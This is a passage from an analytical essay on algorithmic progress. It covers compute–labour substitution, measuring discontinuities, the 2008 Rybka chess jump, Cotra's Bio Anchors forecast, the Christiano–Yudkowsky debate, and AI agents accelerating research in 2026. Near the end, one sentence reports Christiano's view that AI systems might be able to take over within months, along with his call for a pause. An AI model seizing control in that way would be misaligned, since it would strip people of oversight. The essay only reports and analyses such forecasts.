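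The remaining data fit the research-effort explanation fairly well. The estimates imply that the number of authors grew by roughly 90% a year in computer vision, where efficiency doubled every nine months, and by about 8% a year in linear programming, where it doubled every six years. But compute for experiments also grew quickly in computer vision, and Erdil and colleagues warn that leaving out such an input can make the results misleading. In chess, they measure research effort by counting the tests that a network of computers ran on new versions of Stockfish, so their measure largely reflects compute.

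Cunningham and colleagues include compute among the research inputs for language models. They assume that algorithmic efficiency, staff and compute have each grown about threefold a year, which gives a return of about 1. Because staff and compute grew at the same rate, the data cannot show which input mattered.

### Can researchers replace compute?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs uses σ% more compute per researcher. Compute and researchers are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

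For example, if both inputs have equal weight and the number of researchers rises 100-fold with no added compute, effective research effort rises 30-fold when σ = 2 but only doubles when σ = 0.5. In the second case, adding even more researchers would not raise it beyond that.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model, in which research uses raw compute, gives a σ of 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that compute and labor look like good substitutes.

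The second model counts only experiments near the size of the company's largest models. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though each operation became cheaper. This model gives an estimate for σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data are too weak to choose between the two. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many wages are guesses from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.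 They cite a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%.

Newer theory has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI systems could replace human researchers but deliberately leaves out limits on experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

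### If hardware growth slows

A slowdown in chip improvement alone might matter less than Hanson expected, because companies can buy more chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, while a dollar buys about 30% more computation each year. If computation stopped getting cheaper but spending kept growing at the same rate, capacity would still grow about 2.5-fold a year.

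The effect would be larger if spending stopped growing too. Suppose that compute then grows by only 30% a year while research staff still triples, and that the return to research effort stays at 1. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency would grow at these rates:

| How well researchers replace compute | Growth in efficiency per year |
|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1.3-fold |
| Partly (σ = 1, with equal weights) | 2-fold |
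| Easily (σ above 1) | 3-fold |

The first row would confirm Hanson's prediction that algorithmic progress slows when hardware progress does, while the last row would refute it. But staff numbers could not keep tripling for long, so even the rate in the last row would eventually fall unless AI systems took over some of the research.

The first row may be too pessimistic if researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models. Those experiments have become more expensive because the models keep growing. If companies stopped enlarging their models, the same research budget would buy more of these experiments each year as computation became cheaper.

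## Was algorithmic progress smooth?

Progress looks smooth over decades in records that combine many games or problems, but uneven in individual years, programs and problems. Total performance can also look smooth even when the algorithms improved in large steps, especially if hardware improved at the same time.

People call a trend smooth when it has no large jumps, has a constant rate, or could have been predicted. A trend can be smooth in one of these senses but not another. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), land speed records have no jump of ten years or more relative to steady growth across all records, but their growth rate rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the time jet-propelled cars appeared.

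A jump can also be predictable. In 1957 the first intercontinental missile put the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic about 500 years ahead of its trend. Grace (2020) pointed out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that people following rocket development could have predicted this. Such a missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must travel far faster than any plane to get across.

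### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is:

(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95 years

AI Impacts (2019) calculates the old rate from the first and last points of the period its researchers regard as the current trend. They also judge whether that trend is linear or exponential, which can determine the result. For example, the steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if, as the data suggest, the growth rate had been rising towards a limit date.

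Because the method subtracts the years that passed, it detects early progress rather than sudden progress. If a field makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth in a day, the method gives a discontinuity of zero.

The measure is also demanding in fast-moving fields. Where efficiency doubles every year, an algorithm must improve it roughly a thousandfold to put the field ten years ahead.

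AI Impacts applied the method to 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the energy of particle accelerators. It found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of them and of at least a century in 15. Many of these trends were too noisy or sparse for a jump to mean much, so it separately marked clear departures from an established trend. Only ten events caused clear jumps of a century or more. Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest, about 7,000 years. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT by weight, and the first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power.

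Clear jumps of this size appeared in 32% of the trends and accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress on average. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. The rate would be 8% under its assumption that a third of these met AI Impacts' stricter standard.

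Two of the 38 trends concern AI: the rating of the best chess program and the error rate in the ImageNet contest. Neither had a jump equal to ten years of progress. For ImageNet, only two earlier years were available for comparison with AlexNet's win in 2012.

Whether progress looks smooth seems to depend on what is measured. AI Impacts found 32 large jumps across 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but none across six trends in how well a product does its main job. Chess ratings and solving times are closer to the second kind of measure, so they may be less prone to jumps, though six trends are too few to be confident of this.

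### The 2008 chess jump

Grace described progress in chess as so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. The year-end ratings that AI Impacts used come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association. The top rating rose from 1,631 in 1984 to 2,935 in 2007, or about 57 points a year. By the end of 2008 it was 3,238, a gain of 303 points in one year:

303 / 57 − 1 ≈ 4.3 years

The association had begun testing programs on a faster computer with four processor cores at the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook Rybka 2.3.1.

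Grace separated the effects of the new hardware and the new program by looking at rating lists whose hardware had not changed. The top ratings on those lists also jumped, so the new program must have caused part of the rise. The Swedish list's 303-point jump was roughly 120 points larger, and the average program on that list also gained about 120 points when the hardware changed. That leaves about 180 points, or 60% of the jump, for the better program.

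The association later tested the new program on the old computer, which gives a more direct answer. ChessBase's *rybka fritz lead on the computer rating lists* reports these ratings:

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Rybka 2.3.1 | 2,925 | – |
| Deep Rybka 3 | 3,066 | 3,227 |

On the old computer, the new program was 141 points stronger than its predecessor. Moving it to the new computer added 161 points. By this measure, the program accounts for 47% of the jump. That is less than Grace's figures imply, because Rybka gained more from the new hardware than the average program did. In the same list, the new hardware added 166 points to Fritz, 130 to Shredder and 124 to Junior.

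The split is still approximate. The rating of 3,066 came from only 190 games, with a margin of error of about 50 points. That margin alone means the program's share could be anywhere from 30 to 64%. SSDF (2020), a later edition of the list, gives Deep Rybka 3 a similar rating on the old computer, 3,072 after 372 games. Shapley shares can't be calculated because the list has no rating for Rybka 2.3.1 on the new computer.

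Other lists also show that the new program was a large step, but their estimates of its size differ. Banks (2008), in *CCRL update (22nd August 2008)*, put Rybka 3 ahead of every rival program by 150 points, with time limits adjusted to the same reference computer as before. That is a lead over competitors and does not show how much Rybka had improved. Schüle (2008), in *CEGT*, put Rybka 3 about 80 points above the previous version in slow games.

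Whether this counts as a jump in algorithms depends on the trend used for comparison. A gain of 141 points in one year is about 1.5 years ahead of the overall trend of 57 points a year. But part of that trend came from faster computers. If better programs accounted for half of it, or 28 points a year, the gain was about four years ahead of the software trend.

The jump also disappears over a longer period. The top rating barely moved for the next five years and was 3,241 at the end of 2013, 34 points below what the 1984–2007 trend would have predicted. By the end of 2018 the trend would have predicted 3,559 and the actual rating was 3,502, an error of one year's progress. For 2008 the error would have been almost 250 points, so chess ratings were much easier to predict over a decade than over a year.

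Steady progress in other domains has not always continued. The factoring record, for example, has fallen well behind the trend that Grace found.

### How averaging creates smoothness

Grace found that the time needed to solve SAT instances fell by an average of 35% from one competition to the next, two years later, but few instances were close to that average. The reductions across all 189 instances were spread almost evenly from zero to nearly 100%. About 6% of the solving times changed by less than 1%, and a few instances took two to ten times as long as before.

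The spread was similar for randomly generated problems. At the 25th percentile of difficulty, types of problem that had taken less than a second became about 25% slower each year, while those that had taken more than 100 seconds became 76% faster.

A simple example shows how averages hide such differences. Suppose there are 100 problems, and each year each one has a one-in-ten chance of becoming ten times as fast to solve and otherwise stays the same. The speed of solving any one problem is flat for long periods and jumps tenfold about once a decade. But the average speed across all 100, calculated on a log scale, rises by about 26% a year, and in most years by between 17% and 35%.

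Averaging smooths out jumps on individual problems only if the jumps are independent. If one discovery makes all 100 problems ten times as fast to solve in the same year, the average jumps too. A smooth average is therefore evidence against frequent discoveries that help every problem at once, but it provides little information about the history of any particular problem.

Averaging over time also makes progress look steadier, because it mixes large gains with small ones. In tests of CPLEX, an integer programming solver, some releases brought more than five times as much progress as others.

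Grace suggested in 2020 that jumpy trends in narrow areas might average out in broader ones, but she noticed an exception. A new technology can improve steadily for years without affecting the overall record because an older one is still ahead. When the new one overtakes it, the record suddenly starts to rise faster. Planes, for example, had been getting faster since 1903, but they affected the record for crossing the Atlantic only in 1919, when a plane could fly the whole distance. The first flight across was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships.

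Some measurements make progress look less smooth than it was. The Ing Challenges in Go recorded progress only in steps of two handicap stones, so a program that improved by one stone a year would have appeared to make no progress one year and gain two stones the next. On one chess rating list, all the top programs lost about 200 points at the same time in 2012. The programs could not have become weaker, so Grace inferred that the testers had changed their method.

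### How the scale changes the picture

Suppose that a chess program's speed keeps doubling at regular intervals. Assume that each doubling adds 60 Elo points, the figure Grace found in chess forums, and that searching one level deeper takes six times as much work:

| Doublings of speed | Positions searched per move | Extra levels of search | Extra Elo | Score against the original program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
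| 0 | 1 million | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 32 million | 1.9 | 300 | 85% |
| 10 | 1 billion | 3.9 | 600 | 97% |

The same history can look explosive, steady or nearly finished, depending on the measure. The number of positions grows exponentially, while the Elo rating grows in a straight line. Search depth grows with the logarithm of speed, as Grace notes, so it also rises by the same amount with each doubling of speed. The score against the original program rises quickly at first and then levels off.

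Grace concluded that progress that slows on one scale always speeds up on another. The best scale depends on the purpose. A translation program probably gains more usefulness when its accuracy rises from 90% to 91% than from 30% to 31%, so progress can slow in percentage points without slowing in usefulness.

However, some slowdowns still appear after a sensible change of scale. In Grace's records for parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence), the best accuracy was 77% in 1989, 90% in 1992 and 93.2% in 2008. The error rate therefore fell from 23% to 10% in the first three years (24% a year), and then to 6.8% over the next sixteen (2% a year). Differences between the tests used may explain part of the slowdown.

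### Gradual improvement or rare large steps?

The main evidence for gradual progress comes from tracking whole programs. Chess and Go programs improved for decades at a fairly regular rate. In the NanoGPT speedrun, 77 records produced a 31-fold speedup, an average of less than 5% each. These programs have many parts, and many people work on them, so small gains accumulate.

The top chess programs on the CCRL list improved mostly in small steps between 2006 and 2013, but a few large steps supplied most of the gain. The lead changed to a new program or version 14 times. Twelve of these changes are hard to see in Grace's graph, while two versions of Rybka produced obvious jumps.

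The case for rare large steps comes from histories of single problems and attempts to trace progress to particular ideas. In João Marques-Silva's records, when solvers could not finish an instance within the time limit, the next generation could often solve it in a modest time. Later gains were usually smaller. In the textbook survey, the average algorithm family had fewer than two algorithms that improved on the first one. The survey makes progress look less smooth than it was, because its measure leaves out many smaller gains.

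Gundlach and colleagues argue that algorithmic progress in language models consists of long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture, because they estimate that the switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain. But their experiments include only one such switch, too few to show how often large steps occur.

These two accounts can describe the same events. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so one large change in design can look like years of gradual improvement as developers train larger models. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that measured algorithmic progress may look steady more because compute grew steadily than because discoveries arrived steadily.

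### Steady totals and uneven algorithms

A steady total does not show that algorithms improved steadily, because faster hardware may have filled the gaps. The Swedish chess ratings allow a partial check, since the association used the same computer for several years at a time:

| Period | Computer | Average gain per year | Smallest and largest yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | Athlon, 1.2 GHz | 38 | 8 and 94 |
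| 2007–2008 | Changed during the year | 303 | – |
| 2008–2016 | Four-core Intel, 2.4 GHz | 16 | −11 and 54 |
| 2001–2016 | All | 44 | −11 and 303 |

The average gain of 44 points a year is not far below the earlier trend of 57. But the gains on a fixed computer were smaller and uneven, and nearly half of the total gain came in the year the hardware changed. Some of the variation is noise, since the ratings of the leading programs often had margins of error of 25 points or more. The declines must be noise or adjustments to the list, because the older programs were still available.

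The main statistical studies of image classifiers and language models cannot show whether algorithms improved steadily, because their formulas assume a constant rate of improvement.

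## Can these trends be extended to general AI capability?

These trends can be extended to general AI only with assumptions that nobody has been able to test. They measure how fast known tasks get cheaper, but forecasting when general AI will arrive also requires an estimate of how much compute it would need. The best-known such forecast, from 2020, now looks too late, mainly because it assumed that algorithms would improve slowly.

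### From a rate to a date

Definitions of general AI differ, but forecasters usually mean a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Measure how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for particular tasks, such as classifying images.
2. Assume that the compute needed for general AI falls at a similar rate.
3. Estimate how much compute general AI would need with today's algorithms.
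4. Project how much compute developers will be able to afford each year.
5. Find the year in which they can afford the required amount.

Researchers have measured the growth of compute and the rate of algorithmic progress on particular tasks. Applying that rate to general AI relies on analogy, and any estimate of the compute general AI would require is a guess, since nobody has built such a system.

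If developers need G times their present effective compute, and the growth rates stay constant, the wait is:

years = log₂(G) / (1/a + 1/c)

Here a is the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency in years and c is the doubling time of compute. Suppose G is 1,000, or almost exactly ten doublings:

| Growth in compute | Algorithms double every year | Algorithms double every three years |
|---|---|---|
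| None | 10 years | 30 years |
| Doubling every two years | 6.6 years | 12 years |
| 4.1-fold a year | 3.3 years | 4.2 years |

The choice of doubling time moves the date by twenty years if the whole 1,000-fold saving has to come from algorithms, but by less than one year if compute also grows 4.1-fold a year, the trend for notable models. The estimate of G matters in every row, because every wait in the table doubles if developers need a million times their present effective compute.

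### How Cotra used the data

The researcher Ajeya Cotra made this calculation in a 2020 report known as *Bio Anchors*. She wanted to forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For the rate of algorithmic progress, she started with the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had found for image classifiers and the 13 months they gave for integer programming.

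Cotra chose not to examine Grace's survey in detail, because it mostly predates modern neural networks and its results are hard to convert into savings of compute. She relied instead on Christiano's judgment that the six domains fitted halving times of 13 to 36 months. That range summarizes Grace's results only loosely. SAT solving times took more than three years to halve in Grace's detailed competition results, and would take more than six at the rate of roughly 10% a year she gives in her conclusion. Her machine learning records gave no rate.

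Cotra then slowed these rates to one halving every 2 to 3.5 years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective, quotes her reasons. Large groups of researchers had worked directly on the measured benchmarks, but nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model, because nobody had trained one. Such a model might also require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her forecasting model, and that many readers would want to change her numbers.

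She combined six guesses about the compute that a transformative model would need, each with its own rate and a limit on how much algorithms could save:

| Basis of the guess | Operations needed with 2020 algorithms | Halving time | Limit on savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a human brain computes while growing up | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Brain-like network, very short tasks | 10^31 | 3 years | 100-fold |
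| Network with about as much information as the human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-like network, medium-length tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-like network, very long tasks | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| What all animal brains computed during evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The limit on algorithmic savings matters as well as their rate. If the compute needed halves every two years, a 1,000-fold saving takes twenty years. If it falls threefold a year, which is close to later estimates for language models, the same saving takes just over six years, so developers would have reached a 1,000-fold limit in 2026. Either the assumed limit was too low or these savings should soon stop.

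### Why the forecast now looks too late

Cotra's forecast had a median date of 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions behind her forecast and a later version by Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's data. As Astral Codex Ten reports, the two models assumed effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 10.7-fold. They assumed algorithmic efficiency grew 30% a year, compared with Epoch AI's figure of threefold.

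A simplified calculation shows how much each error mattered. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020, and the guess for medium-length tasks is roughly twelve orders of magnitude higher. The table assumes constant growth and leaves out Cotra's limits, so its first date is earlier than hers.

| Growth rates used | Growth in effective compute per year | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 3.6-fold | 2042 |
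| Epoch AI's rate for compute only | 4.7-fold | 2038 |
| Epoch AI's rate for algorithms only | 8.3-fold | 2033 |
| Both of Epoch AI's rates | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

Correcting the algorithmic rate alone removes nine of the ten years. About a third of the error in that rate, on a log scale, came from Cotra's decision to slow the measured trend. The rest came from the measured trend itself, in which the compute required halved every 16 months, a gain of only 1.7-fold each year.

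Astral Codex Ten attributes the starting point to AlexNet's accuracy, which was an easy target by 2019. That explanation is doubtful, because Erdil and Besiroglu's model also gives a fast rate near AlexNet's level. The threefold rate is also an estimate, and Ho and colleagues' interval for language models runs from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. With the lower value, the last date in the table would be 2035.

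Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030. This agrees with many forecasts made in 2026, but the agreement does not show that the estimate of required compute is right. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had criticised Cotra for using single values for the halving times instead of ranges that could change over time. The single values made her model too confident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median 2026 forecast.

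### Where the analogy may fail

SAT solvers can be scored on a fixed set of problems, but there is no such set or score for general capability. Brundage noted the common view in 2015 that progress had been fast in AI's subfields but more limited in systems that combine them. A company with one program that handles language well and another that handles perception still can't automate a customer service job that needs both unless someone can combine the programs.

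Language models have weakened this objection, because researchers can now test one system on many kinds of work. They still have to decide which score counts as general AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, used METR's time horizon, which measures how long people take to do the coding tasks that an AI system can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they don't know what horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would.

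If no earlier algorithm could do a task with any amount of compute, the new ability can't be measured as a saving in compute. Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's method partly for this reason, since he expected a change of approach that no efficiency factor could describe.

Astral Codex Ten replies that no such change had occurred by 2026 and that scaling laws had mostly held. The nearest case was the move to models that use more compute while answering, around 2024. This record is good evidence about AI's abilities so far, but it cannot rule out a later obstacle. Yudkowsky's argument also pointed towards earlier dates. He reasoned that if the current approach would take until the 2050s, people would probably find a better one first.

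The third difficulty is that some algorithms save more at larger scale, so a forecaster can't treat algorithms and compute as independent. If all future savings behaved like the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows with roughly the cube root of compute, a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute would require 178 times as much actual compute. Developers would reach that level in 3.7 years if compute grew 4.1-fold a year. If compute stopped growing, they would never reach it, but the formula with separate doubling times would still give a date. A forecaster can reasonably use the rate measured in the largest training runs only when assuming that those runs will keep growing.

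Finally, every historical rate comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. Later models are designed to correct for this. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE divide research into many tasks and estimate how much effective compute must increase for AI to go from performing 20% of them to all of them. Research speeds up as AI takes over tasks, and adding this feedback to Davidson's model moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

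### Christiano and Yudkowsky on sudden change

Forecasters also used these records to argue about how suddenly general AI might arrive. Christiano expected a fairly continuous rise over several years, while Yudkowsky thought AI might pass a threshold and then improve extremely fast. In a discussion in September 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky tested these views on Go, where Grace had found progress of about one stone a year.

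Christiano argued that the first AlphaGo was close to this trend. It was four or five stones stronger than the programs of four years earlier, and he attributed one of those stones to its larger computer. AlphaGo Zero was about eight stones stronger than the first AlphaGo, and he initially judged it to be five or six years ahead of the trend.

He then repeated the calculation in Elo points. The new program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in five years, or 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for faster hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play, his best guess was about ten years.

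Yudkowsky suspected that measuring Go strength in stones made AlphaGo's jump look smaller, and that people could search the past for a measure that made events look predictable. Christiano replied that the one-stone trend came from a graph made before AlphaGo. That answers the charge of hindsight, but Yudkowsky was right that the choice of measure matters. Christiano's own estimate had doubled within hours, mostly because he changed the measure.

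The two also drew different lessons from the same jump. Christiano thought that large jumps mostly happen in small fields where few people are trying, as in computer Go before DeepMind. He thought that important technologies progress more steadily because they attract investment, and that deep learning had already become an industry of this kind. Yudkowsky replied that people who like smooth graphs can always find industries that have them. He thought general AI would resemble a single invention more than the output of an industry, and gave the example of a self-replicating organism, where someone with 95% of the technology would not get even 10% of the effect.

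Cotra suggested that the disagreement was less about jumps in the technology than about how much the world would change first because of earlier systems. Records of progress in Go or chess can't settle that question, because Go and chess programs did not do AI research or much other economically useful work. The Go record does show that predictions from a well-established trend can be off by about a decade.

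A later wager was not much more informative. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Google and OpenAI models reached gold-medal level in 2025. Christiano had said in advance that a win would raise his probability of a very fast transition from 30% to 50%, but that it would provide little evidence about extending trends, because there was almost no trend to extend. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve.

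Gradual progress can be fast. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon. Christiano thought AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

### The plateaus of 2013

Grace's own survey can be used to test extrapolation. She reported "steeply diminishing" progress in percentage accuracy across many areas of machine learning. For speech, she cited Roger Moore, who wrote in 2012 that automatic transcription of conversations seemed to be levelling off with 20 to 50% of the words wrong. Parsing had improved by only about three percentage points in sixteen years.

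Ernest Davis described a pattern behind such plateaus. A trivial method often does fairly well. For example, a program that links each pronoun to the most recent possible noun is right about 75 to 80% of the time. Moderate effort brings a clear gain, and large amounts of data and statistics bring a little more. After that, progress becomes very hard. A translation researcher told him of a score of 0.37 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 0.35 for competitors, and a colleague confirmed that even this gain was difficult. Programs that extract facts from news stories rose from roughly 40% accuracy in 1979 to about 65%, although Davis warned that the figures were not comparable.

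Neural networks soon broke these plateaus. In 2016 Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 5.9% on a standard test of telephone conversations, about the same as that of professional transcribers. Google replaced its phrase-based translation system with a neural network that year, which cut errors by an average of 60% across several language pairs in the company's tests with human raters. By 2019 the best parsers scored about 96% on the usual collection of newspaper text, up from 93.2% in 2008. Language models later made a separate parsing step unnecessary for many purposes.

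Another extrapolation in the survey was too optimistic. Moore extrapolated from how transcription errors for broadcast news fell with more training data, and estimated that they would reach zero after 600,000 to 10 million hours of recordings. In 2022 OpenAI trained its Whisper model on 680,000 hours. It still made mistakes, though it had to handle much more varied speech than news broadcasts.

A forecaster in 2013 could have concluded that the existing methods were nearly exhausted, and would have been largely right. But the curves contained no information about the methods that would replace them. Other evidence did, including AlexNet's recent win, which even Davis found startling. Neural networks were already reducing errors in speech recognition, and faster graphics chips would clearly let researchers train larger ones. This evidence didn't show when the plateaus would end, but it was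 a good reason for wide error bars on any forecast that they would last.

### When AI does the research

By late 2026, AI was doing part of the research that earlier forecasts had left to people. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those involving writing code to run finished models.

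These success rates don't measure how much agents sped up research. If agents instantly did 46% of all research work and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would be 1.85 times as fast. But OpenAI's figure covers only tasks of one length that researchers chose to hand over. Checking failed attempts also takes time, and adding agents doesn't remove the wait for experiments to finish.

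METR estimated the overall speedup more directly. It found that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a log scale, that gives a speedup from AI of:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end. If a 1.7-fold speedup applied fully to algorithmic efficiency, the earlier gain of 2.7-fold a year would become 5.4-fold, with a range of 3.3-fold to 11-fold. Extending the old trend would miss this change, but the estimate is too uncertain to support a precise new trend.

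### What the forecasts of November 2026 rest on

METR's estimate persuaded the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with such an AI would rather dismiss all its human researchers than compete without AI, even if it could employ the best human researchers in the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had previously expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given a 50% chance of such an AI arriving before 2029. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it thought these were unlikely to change the main conclusions.

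The group's other evidence was less dramatic. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure later revised to 75%. By November, METR's figures implied that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the same scenario. Both findings can be right, because the first covers results such as benchmark scores and the second covers the speed of research. But the shorter forecast depends heavily on one recent estimate for one company.

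The group's method also changed during the year. In August, Lifland and colleagues preferred to estimate when AI could automate coding by extrapolating from how much it already sped up programmers. They subtracted 1 from the speedup and assumed that the remainder would keep doubling. For example, if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and the remainder of 0.5 doubles every six months, the speedup will reach five times after eighteen months, or after three years if the remainder doubles once a year. The group also tried extrapolating from company revenue.

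| Part of the forecast | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Past growth in effective compute | Measured trends in compute and algorithmic efficiency |
| Effective compute needed to automate coding | Time horizons, speedups for programmers, revenue |
| Present speedup of research due to AI | METR's estimate for Anthropic |
| Later speedup | Models of how research responds to more AI labour and compute |

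Only the first row is based on the kind of algorithmic trends that Grace and later researchers measured. The recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss is consistent with METR's estimate, but it does not show how much came from better algorithms and how much from more compute. The predicted acceleration through 2027 depends much more on the last row, where estimates of the return to research effort are too imprecise to show whether progress would keep speeding up or slow down again.
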